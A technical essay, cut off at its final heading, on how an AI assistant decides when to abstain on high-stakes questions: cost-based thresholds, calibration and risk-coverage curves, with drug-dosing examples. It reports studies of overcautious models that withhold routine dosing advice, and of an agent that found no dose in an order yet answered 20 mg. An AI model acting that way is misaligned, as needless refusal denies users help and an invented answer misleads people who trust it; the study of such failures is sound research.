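# When an AI Assistant Should Abstain on High-Stakes Factual Questions

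## What abstaining means and what has to be decided

An AI assistant abstains when it declines to give an answer because the answer may be wrong. The more readily it abstains, the fewer mistakes it passes on, but the more useful answers it withholds. Deciding when to abstain is an old problem in statistics that became practical when people began asking language models, which generate text and often have a search tool, about medicine, law and news. The decision can be based on a threshold, t, which is the probability of being correct above which the assistant should answer. Chow's rule (1970) derives t from how serious an error is.

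### One question, four outcomes

Suppose an adult took two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets at noon, the first in several days, and asks an assistant at four o'clock whether it is all right to take two more. The assistant searches a collection of drug labels before it replies. Tylenol's directions for this product allow two 500 mg caplets every six hours and at most six caplets in 24 hours, so the correct answer is no, not before six o'clock.

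The assistant can easily reach a wrong answer. Regular Strength Tylenol comes in 325 mg tablets, and its label allows two every four to six hours. If the assistant finds that label and misses the difference in strength, it will rely on a genuine document to approve the second dose two hours early.

Suppose instead that the assistant notices it has the wrong label and cannot find the right one. It is justified in abstaining, and tells the user that it could not find the directions for this product and that they should read the box or ask a pharmacist. If it had the right label, the same reply would be a needless abstention, and the user would gain nothing from asking.

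Real models produce both kinds of failure. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen. Two annotators used the product labels to mark each question YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS, with AMBIGUOUS mostly for cases where the user had left out necessary information. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because it checked only the 4,000 mg daily total and not the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. Needless abstention appeared when the researchers added a checklist to the prompt, reminding the models to check strength, timing and missing information. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini went from approving 22.8% of the prohibited doses to approving none, and it recognised 95% of the ambiguous questions. But its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%,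 lower than if it had answered YES to everything. These figures imply that it gave the right verdict on only about 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite one.

*AMARIS* (2026), a paper on training models against written grading criteria, describes a milder case. Asked whether to double the next dose of amoxicillin after missing one, a model declined to advise and referred the user to a doctor or pharmacist. After the researchers' system revised the criteria, the model gave the usual advice to take the missed dose when the user remembers it, skip it if the next is almost due, and not double up.

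The two failures are rarely equally harmful. Patients normally take methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and some cancers, once a week. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* describes an inquiry the NHS opened in 2000 after a patient died from accidentally taking too high a dose every day. An unnecessary call to a pharmacist is a small inconvenience by comparison, though such calls add up across many thousands of routine questions.

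"Justified" is also ambiguous. If t is 0.9 and an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, abstaining is the right decision, yet four out of five such abstentions will withhold a correct answer. Researchers score abstentions after the fact in different ways. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an abstention as justified if the model's original answer was wrong. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, compares the abstention with a human label for whether the question called for one. The two methods disagree when the model abstains on a question with no supporting evidence but its original answer was a lucky guess.

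### Refusals, and reasons to abstain

Assistants also refuse harmful requests. Wen and colleagues count these refusals as abstention, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals based on policy or safety. Separating harm-based refusals from abstention due to uncertainty makes sense here because they require different tests. Refusing to explain how to make a poison can be right even when the explanation would be accurate, so a threshold on the probability of being correct is irrelevant to that decision.

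Inside the models, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are less distinct. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of matched prompts in which, for example, one version asks about something that does not exist and another about a real but sensitive target. They measured how the internal activity of six models shifted between prompts that drew a refusal and near-identical prompts that did not. The average shifts for the two kinds of refusal were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean identical directions). A classifier trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. Training a model to refuse harmful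 requests may therefore also change how often it claims not to know things, so it is worth measuring the two separately.

When an assistant does abstain, its reason for abstaining determines what it should do next. In the Tylenol case, a model working from memory may never have learned the six-hour interval, so it should look it up. An assistant with search may have retrieved the wrong label, so it should search further. Or the user may not have mentioned when the first dose was, and the assistant has to ask because no label contains that information. Kirichenko and colleagues give a similar example in which a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Wen and colleagues likewise recommend treating abstention as a step towards getting more information. Some questions, however, can't be answered, because nobody knows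 the answer or because they rest on a false premise. Abstention, perhaps with an explanation, is the natural end of the exchange only for these questions.

Models are not good at telling these reasons apart. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on difficult questions without a search tool. The models had to either answer or identify the obstacle as a defect in the question or a limit of their own. The researchers scored each kind of recognition from 0 to 100, counting both misses and false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for recognising defective questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. In mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, solved 80% of the answerable problems but scored zero for recognising its own limits. The version without the extra reasoning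 scored 84.8 on the same measure. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training leads a model to treat problems as solvable, so it attributes its failures to the question. An assistant like that would ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and selects one. Write x for the question and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then the product of the steps, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out:

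$$P(\text{answer}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

No step in the procedure checks whether the sentence is true, and the model produces one even when the training text didn't contain the fact. It produces "I don't know" the same way, when training or the prompt has made those tokens likely.

The model's knowledge is also fixed after training, so it can be incomplete or out of date. The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic arrangement. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever finds the passages that seem to match it, and the model generates its answer from the question and those passages.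 In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when to search, while in an agent the model chooses whether to search, what for, and how many times.

Each step can lose the fact that matters. Tang and colleagues note that splitting documents at a fixed length cuts some of them off mid-thought, and a cut in the wrong place could separate "every 6 hours" from the name of the product it applies to. To decide whether to abstain, the assistant therefore has to judge whether it has sufficient evidence, meaning retrieved text that contains enough to settle the question. Text that is on the right topic but insufficient can do harm. Kousar and colleagues gave eight models a sheet of correct dosing facts, which could not include the time of the user's last dose. All eight became more accurate, but six got worse at recognising questions with missing information. GPT-5.4-mini caught 69% of those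 questions without the sheet and 33% with it.

An assistant may still answer when its search finds nothing. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that had to read a drug dose from a physician's order. The agent noted that the order gave no dose and that it could not decide between 15 and 20 mg, searched for other files, found none, and answered 20 mg. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that search tools make it more important for a model to recognize its own uncertainty, because it has to judge when to look something up and how far to trust what comes back.

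### Confidence scores

To apply a threshold, an assistant needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A confidence score is any number used to rank answers by that likelihood. It could be the probability from the formula above or a figure the model states in words, such as "80% sure". A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if the tokens in a three-token answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Longer answers automatically get lower products, so researchers often take the T-th root, which here gives 0.88. Taking the root raises the score by 20 points without changing the answer or its chance of being correct.

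A score can be good in two senses. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you bet each time that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

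Either property can be present without the other. Suppose an assistant drafts ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and two different methods score them:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Six correct answers | 0.60 each | 0.98 each |
| Four wrong answers | 0.60 each | 0.90 each |
| Calibration | perfect | bad: none of the answers at 0.90 is correct |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Result at t = 0.75 | abstains on all ten | answers all ten, four wrongly |

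Score A matches the accuracy on average but can't help choose between answers, a problem Yona and colleagues illustrate with the same constant 0.6. Score B looks worse at t = 0.75 but is much more useful once the cut-off is adjusted. Testing it on questions with known answers would show that a cut-off of 0.95 lets through exactly the six correct answers. Rescaling score A can't achieve this, because rescaling a score without changing the order of the answers doesn't change its AUROC.

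Real scores fall between these extremes, and weak discrimination can mean losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at about 0.95 and above. Choosing a score can also require a compromise between discrimination and calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that, in high-stakes domains, the methods with the best discrimination were not the best calibrated.

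### Where to put the decision

A developer can place the decision in the prompt, in the model's training, or in software outside the model.

The easiest place to put an abstention rule is the prompt, where the developer writes it into the instructions and relies on the model to follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on 12 versions of four small open models, with the threshold stated in the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the stakes.

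Training builds the decision into the model. One method that Zhang and colleagues examined, TruthRL, scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The resulting models abstain well, but each answers a fixed share of questions, called its coverage, so a hospital and a quiz app using the same model would get the same degree of caution. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

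Software outside the model can instead compare a confidence score with a cut-off and withhold any answer that scores below it. An operator can quickly change this external threshold without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a strong external score at equal coverage and found them about equally good at abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong. On average, these questions made up 84.3% of abstentions with TruthRL and 84.6% with the external score. The model trained with TruthRL still made fewer errors, because its training had also made it better at answering.

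How well an external threshold works depends on the questions used to set it. Moon converted a score into probabilities using one collection of trivia questions, then applied the threshold to another. At t = 0.75, this did worse than telling the model that it could reply "I abstain".

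## Setting the threshold from costs: Chow's rule

A threshold of 0.75, like the one in Moon's tests, is right only if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how errors and abstentions trade off in pattern-recognition systems, such as a machine that reads printed characters and leaves doubtful ones to a person.

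In the original form of the rule, an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and abstaining (Chow's word is "reject") costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If the most likely answer has probability p of being correct, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no more than d, which means when

$$p \ge 1-d$$

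With d = 0.05, for example, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. No other rule that abstains equally often makes fewer errors, because Chow's rule abstains on the cases where the answer is most likely to be wrong.

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that with only two possible labels, there is no reason to abstain once d reaches 0.5, because a random guess has an average cost of 0.5. On open questions, any value of d up to 1 can affect the decision to abstain, because an assistant's best draft may have a low chance of being correct, such as 10%.

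### From costs to a threshold

Chow's costs leave out the good that a correct answer does. To include it, give each outcome a value u. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

$$p\,u_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,u_{\text{wrong}} \ge u_{\text{abstain}}$$

and solving for p gives the general threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{u_{\text{abstain}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}$$

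Putting in 0, −1 and −d for correct, wrong and abstain recovers 1 − d. The units don't matter, because multiplying all three values by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the threshold where it was. We can therefore fix two of them by convention. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Highest acceptable chance of error |
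|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

L is the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one error. Solving the formula for L gives L = t/(1 − t), which is useful for checking a threshold that someone chose because it sounded strict. An operator who picks 0.9 is assuming that nine correct answers make up for one error, which would be hard to defend for a question about how often to take methotrexate.

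Scoring schemes that look different can imply the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so at τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. Dividing these scores by 0.15 gives the convention above, with L at about 5.7. One of Moon's prompts has no penalties and awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, which again makes t = 0.75. None of these schemes gives a model its true probability of being correct, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, and models told the scoring rule may not follow it.

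### What abstaining is worth

Fixing the value of abstaining at 0 is convenient, but it hides the question of what happens to the user next. Suppose a correct answer about a drug is worth 1 and a wrong one −20, and consider three users who differ only in where they can turn if the assistant abstains:

| Fallback | Value of abstaining | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
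| The user can find out with some effort | 0.2 | 0.962 | 3.8% |
| A pharmacist is at hand | 0.6 | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| Nobody else can be asked | −0.5 | 0.929 | 7.1% |

The harm from a wrong answer is the same in every row, but the acceptable chance of error is almost four times as high for the user with nobody to ask as for the user with a pharmacist. If we rescale the values so that abstaining is worth 0 and a correct answer 1, L is 51.5 with the pharmacist and 13 with nobody to ask. L depends on the user's fallback as well as the harm, so an operator who considers only the harm will get it wrong. The same assistant should abstain more readily inside a pharmacy's own app than for someone alone at night with no phone signal, although the second situation sounds more dangerous.

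*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a benchmark of 15,000 questions, half of which have an answer. Declining an answerable question carries a penalty of C, so the threshold for these questions is (L − C)/(1 + L). By default, C = 2. The median question has L = 2, so its threshold is zero and the model should answer however unsure it is. The most dangerous question has L at about 105, which gives a threshold of 0.97.

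Lei and colleagues justify C by imagining that each needless abstention sends the user to a service with limited capacity, such as customer support. C is then the benefit of the service having room for one more user. If the service is overwhelmed, C rises and the assistant should answer more often, even though errors are as harmful as before.

By contrast, the threshold rises when the question may have no answer. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that gives a full point for declining a question the database cannot answer. If the probability that a question is unanswerable is ε, abstaining scores ε on average, and the threshold becomes (L + ε)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and ε = 0.1, it rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

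### Searching again

An assistant with a search tool has a third option. Suppose L = 19, so that t = 0.95, and the draft answer has p = 0.8. Answering now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3.0, and abstaining is worth 0. A further search costs k, which covers computing, delay and the user's patience, and it is equally likely to move p up to 0.99 or down to 0.61. At 0.99 the assistant should answer, which is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80. At 0.61 answering would be worth −6.8, so it should abstain for 0. Searching is therefore worth

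$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0 - k = 0.40 - k$$

and is the best of the three options if k is below 0.40.

All of that value comes from the chance that the search changes the decision. If the possible results had been 0.85 and 0.75, the assistant would have abstained either way and the search would have been worth −k. For the same reason, searching can be worthwhile when p is already above the threshold. Suppose every search costs 0.1 and ends at 0.99 or 0.61, with probabilities that make the results average to the starting p. The assistant should then abstain below about 0.66, answer above about 0.98, and search in between. At 0.96, it should therefore search first, even though an answer would pass Chow's rule.

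Doctors have used this structure for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the first threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without further tests above the second.

An assistant that can search repeatedly also has to know when to stop. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching or pay a fee to ask a busy human. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success times what success would save in fees and waiting time. Each failure makes success on the next attempt less likely, so the agent only has to count failures and stop at a fixed number. If the fee is small, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.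 *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would cost more than it gains. In the example with p = 0.8, a check that showed for certain whether the draft was correct would be worth 0.8, so no check of that draft is worthwhile if it costs more.

The hard part is estimating the gain. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) compared rules for deciding whether to search. Estimating the gain separately for each question added 2.48 utility points over the best fixed policy. Estimating the cost separately added only 0.68, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The gain estimates came from labelled trial runs on the same questions, and the benchmark didn't count those runs as a cost, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a deployed assistant.

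*BELIEFRAG* (2026) applies the same idea in a retrieval system. When confidence is low, the system estimates whether one more retrieval is likely to make the evidence sufficient. It abstains only if the evidence is inadequate and further retrieval seems unlikely to help. If only the user has the missing information, the assistant can ask for it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from asking the user against the burden of being asked. Its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across four kinds of task, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points where the burden of questions was high.

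### Setting a target instead of a cost

Many operators would find it easier to say "no more than 5% of answers may be wrong" than to assign a cost to an error. The cost of an error and the cost of abstaining may also be in different units, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives as a reason to avoid specifying them. The paper compares Chow's cost-based formulation with two that use targets. In the bounded-risk formulation, which the paper calls "bounded-improvement", the system answers as many questions as it can while keeping selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, within a limit. In the bounded-abstention formulation, it minimizes selective risk while answering at least a set share of questions.

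Franc and colleagues proved that the same form of strategy is optimal for all three formulations. The system ranks questions by expected loss, which is the chance of error when answers are simply right or wrong. It answers questions below a cut-off and abstains on those above it. If some questions fall exactly on the cut-off, it may have to answer a random share of them to meet the target.

An example with 100 questions shows how the cut-offs differ. The assistant's draft has p = 0.99 on 60 questions, 0.90 on 20 and 0.70 on the other 20.

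| What the operator sets | Questions answered | Selective risk | Total value at L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty of 19 | the 60 at 0.99 | 1% | 48 |
| Coverage of at least 80% | the 80 at 0.90 or above | 3.25% | 28 |
| Selective risk of at most 5% | the same 80, plus 5.6 on average of those at 0.70 | 5% | 0 |

A 5% limit on selective risk is therefore much more permissive than a threshold of 0.95. The limit applies to the average, so the 60 safe answers can offset a few that each have a 30% chance of being wrong. If an error is 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good, an assistant that reaches the 5% limit does no more good than one that never answers.

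Targets do have a practical advantage, which is that they require only good discrimination. Applying t = 0.95 directly requires good calibration as well.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to Chow's rule is that it needs correct probabilities, and this problem becomes more serious as the stakes rise. Each percentage point by which the assistant overestimates p inflates the expected value of answering by (1 + L)/100. That is 0.2 at L = 19 and 1 at L = 99, the entire value of a correct answer. Suppose L is 19 and drafts with a score of 0.96 are correct only 90% of the time. Under the rule, the assistant answers because the expected value appears to be 0.20, but it is actually −1.0.

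Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that adjusting a single threshold may not correct such errors. In their example, a two-class classifier's estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. Raising the threshold rejects the wrong answers in the first class but also rejects more correct ones in the second, and lowering it does the reverse. No single threshold gives the same decisions as the true probabilities would, but a separate threshold for each class does. Similarly, an assistant might need a higher threshold for drug interactions than for capital cities if its scores for drug interactions turn out to be inflated.

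Fumera and colleagues also report a proof that, at any given rate of abstention, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This is a weak result, since the thresholds are allowed to be equal, which makes them the same as Chow's. Only experiments can show whether better ones can be found from data. Fumera and colleagues tried this on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes such as carrots and bare soil. Class-specific thresholds were more accurate at abstention rates up to 20%. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison, which favours a method with five adjustable numbers over a method with one.

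Another remedy is to correct the probabilities before applying the rule. Song and colleagues did this for agents that answer clinical questions by querying a hospital database. They used a separate classifier to estimate, from each agent's queries and results, the chance that its answer was correct. They then calibrated these estimates on other questions and delivered an answer only if the calibrated figure reached L/(1 + L). GPT-4o, an older model but the strongest of the five they tested, was wrong in 46% of the answers it gave. At L = 1, the filter raised its average score per question from 0.08 to 0.24 and lowered coverage from 84% to 55%. At L = 9, the filter raised the score from −3.02 to 0.03 by delivering almost no answers, and a system that declined every question would have scored the same. Chow's rule can't do better when few of an agent's answers deserve 90% confidence.

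A low p can occur because the outcome is inherently unpredictable or because the system has seen too little data. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose abstaining only for the second reason. Their system estimates its regret, which is its expected extra loss compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, and abstains when the regret exceeds a set cost. It will therefore answer a question with very noisy outcomes if it has enough data on similar cases.

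For settled facts, using regret gives the same result as Chow's rule. An ideal predictor would know the six-hour interval on a Tylenol label for certain, so the system's regret is 1 − p, which is the same chance of error that Chow's rule compares with a fixed cost. The two rules can differ when nobody could know the answer. Suppose an ideal predictor would be right 60% of the time about whether a particular patient will get a side effect, and the assistant would be right 58% of the time. Regret is only 0.02, so the assistant answers, and it is wrong 42% of the time. A wrong answer harms a patient who acts on it just as much if an ideal predictor might have made the same mistake. When errors could do serious harm, Chow's total chance of error therefore seems the better basis for deciding whether to answer.

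Regret looks more useful for deciding whether to search, since it estimates the possible benefit of more data. So far the evidence comes from simulations. Franc and Paplham fitted curves to artificial data in 3,000 trials per setting, and their method had the lowest regret at every sample size, though with small samples it was almost indistinguishable from a rule based on total uncertainty.

### Who should set the costs

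*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors will treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Such intuitions have proved hard to quantify. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that repeated attempts have produced no consensus on how to determine treatment thresholds, and that these thresholds vary with the weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits.

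An assistant with millions of users has this problem on a larger scale. Suppose L is 9 for half of them and 99 for the other half, and the assistant can't tell the two groups apart. The best single threshold comes from the average penalty, L = 54, which gives 0.982. Averaging the two thresholds would give 0.945, which is too low. At 0.982 the assistant withholds an answer with p = 0.95 from everyone. That answer would have been worth 0.5 to the first group and −4.0 to the second, so users with little at stake lose useful answers to protect the rest. Separate thresholds for a pharmacist's tool and a public app would avoid some of this loss, as would asking users about their situation.

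Users know their own circumstances and what they would do without an answer, which is a reason to let them choose L. But someone who asks about methotrexate may not know how dangerous a mistake would be, and when a parent asks about a child's dose, a mistake would harm the child rather than the parent. The operator knows more about typical harms, but it may lose customers when the assistant abstains and suffer little of the harm when the assistant is wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for the operator or a regulator to set a minimum threshold that users could raise. The assistant could also show its probability of being correct and let the user decide, provided that the probability is accurate and people respond to it sensibly.

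Lei and colleagues used comparisons, which are easier to make than absolute judgements, to estimate how harmful errors would be. They showed language models four questions at a time and had them pick the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned the choices into values of L from 0.07 to 105. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 graduate students, who often disagreed among themselves.

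This method can show that one error is ten times as bad as another, but it can't show how bad either is compared with the benefit of a correct answer. Lei and colleagues had to choose that scale, and they set the median L at 2 because people tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If abstaining is worth 0, that puts the threshold for the median question at 0.67. A median L of 20 would have put it at 0.95.

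L is hardest to estimate for rare, severe harms, because it then depends on a very small probability that nobody knows well. Suppose the worst outcome is a million times as bad as a correct answer is good. If one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to it, L is 10 and the threshold is 0.909. At one in 10,000, L is 100 and the threshold is 0.990, and at one in 1,000, L is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.999. Data will seldom show which rate is right, since at one in 10,000 someone would have to follow up about 30,000 wrong answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The range is still useful for some decisions. For example, a draft with p = 0.85 falls below all three thresholds, so the assistant should not give it whichever rate is correct.

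## Risk-coverage curves: how much error each extra answer brings

When an operator lowers the threshold, the assistant answers more questions, and the added answers are the ones it is least sure of. A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors these answers add. An operator needs only a confidence score and a set of questions with known answers to draw the curve, so they can do it before choosing L.

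Suppose an assistant drafts an answer to each of N questions and releases A of them, of which E are wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage } c=\frac{A}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk } r=\frac{E}{A},\qquad \text{joint error rate } e=\frac{E}{N}=c\,r$$

Selective risk matters to a user who has an answer and must decide whether to trust it. The joint error rate matters more to an operator who wants to know how many wrong answers the assistant will give per 1,000 questions. An assistant that never answers has a joint error rate of zero, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to average over. A report of either figure should therefore include coverage.

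### A curve from ten questions

Suppose a confidence score ranks ten draft answers from most to least certain, and those ranked sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The table shows what happens as an operator releases the answers one at a time in that order. In the last two columns, each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses L points.

| Coverage | Answer just added | Selective risk | Joint error rate | Points at L = 1 | Points at L = 3 |
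|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | correct | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | correct | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | correct | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | correct | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | correct | 0% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | wrong | 16.7% | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | correct | 14.3% | 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | correct | 12.5% | 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | wrong | 22.2% | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | wrong | 30.0% | 30% | 4 | −2 |

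The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the error is zero at 50% coverage and 12.5% at 80%. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risk column, 0.096 here, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong answers last and give an AURC of 0.065, while a random order would give 0.30 on average.

In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) drew a risk-coverage curve for a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The network was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 test images, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

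### Where on the curve to stop

At coverage c, the assistant answers a share c − e(c) of all questions correctly and a share e(c) wrongly. Its average utility per question is therefore

$$u(c) = c-(1+L)\,e(c)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point:

$$e'(c)=\frac{1}{1+L}=1-t$$

The slope e′(c) is the chance that the next answer in the ranking is wrong. The operator should keep releasing answers until that chance reaches 1 − t. This is Chow's rule again, except that the operator measures the chance of error from outcomes, so the score doesn't need to be a true probability.

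With only ten questions the slope is jagged, so we measure it over stretches of answers. The first five answers add no errors. The next three add one error, a slope of 1/3, and we group them because the wrong one comes first. The last two are both wrong, a slope of 1. At L = 1, 1 − t is 0.5, so the operator should include the middle stretch and stop at eight answers. At L = 3, 1 − t is 0.25, so the operator should stop at five. At L = 2, 1 − t is 1/3, the same as the slope of the middle stretch, so stopping at either five or eight answers earns 5 points.

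The threshold limits the chance of error on the last answers released, so the selective risk, which is the average error across all released answers, is lower. At L = 1, the operator accepts up to a 50% chance of error on each answer, yet the selective risk at the best stopping point is 12.5%. An operator who mistook the 50% for a limit on selective risk would release all ten answers and earn 4 points instead of 6. Franc and colleagues proved that, for any limit on selective risk, the best cut-off on each answer's chance of error is at least as high as the limit.

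Answering is worthwhile only if the share of released answers that are correct exceeds the threshold, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that stops a model partway through its working when success looks unlikely. Qwen2.5, a small open model, solved 43% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the method abstained on 90% of them, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative at the same abstention rate. Even at 91% correct, answering is worthwhile only if L is below about 10.

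### From no errors to a chosen error rate

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of risk and coverage a system can reach when it must learn from a limited number of labelled examples. They focused on the extreme case of a system that is guaranteed never to be wrong when it answers.

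El-Yaniv and Wiener study a setting without noise, where at least one candidate rule labels every case correctly. The system keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only when they all give the same answer. A correct rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong. They proved that no other error-free strategy answers more questions. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases on which the system abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

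The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many candidate rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of cases for which any error-free system must abstain on everything, even when the rules are as simple as a straight line separating two groups of points. They showed that useful coverage is possible for better-behaved data, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. An assistant that answers open-ended questions has neither a finite list of candidate rules nor noise-free labels, so it may have to abstain on every question if no errors are allowed.

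Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, no longer assumed that the data were free of noise. They showed that a system that can abstain could match the best rule in its class, while the region where it abstains shrinks as the amount of data grows. The exact strategy was too hard to compute, so they approximated it.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the more practical approach of choosing a confidence threshold for an already trained network, so that selective risk stays below a level the user sets. The network is left unchanged, and any confidence score can be used. Their algorithm, SGR ("selection with guaranteed risk"), sorts labelled examples by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle. It counts the errors above the cut-off and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count.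 If this upper bound is below the target, SGR tries a lower cut-off to gain coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. About 13 steps are enough for 5,000 examples. Because the bound at any step could be too low by chance, SGR divides the permitted probability of failure among the steps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set that probability at 0.1%. With a 2% limit on error, a network that sorts images into ten categories answered 85% of the test cases, and one with 100 categories answered 21%. Raising the limit to 5% increased these figures to 96% and 45%. In every experiment they reported, the error on fresh test images stayed below the bound. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Conformal methods, which also set thresholds with guarantees, have a similar requirement.

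### What the area hides

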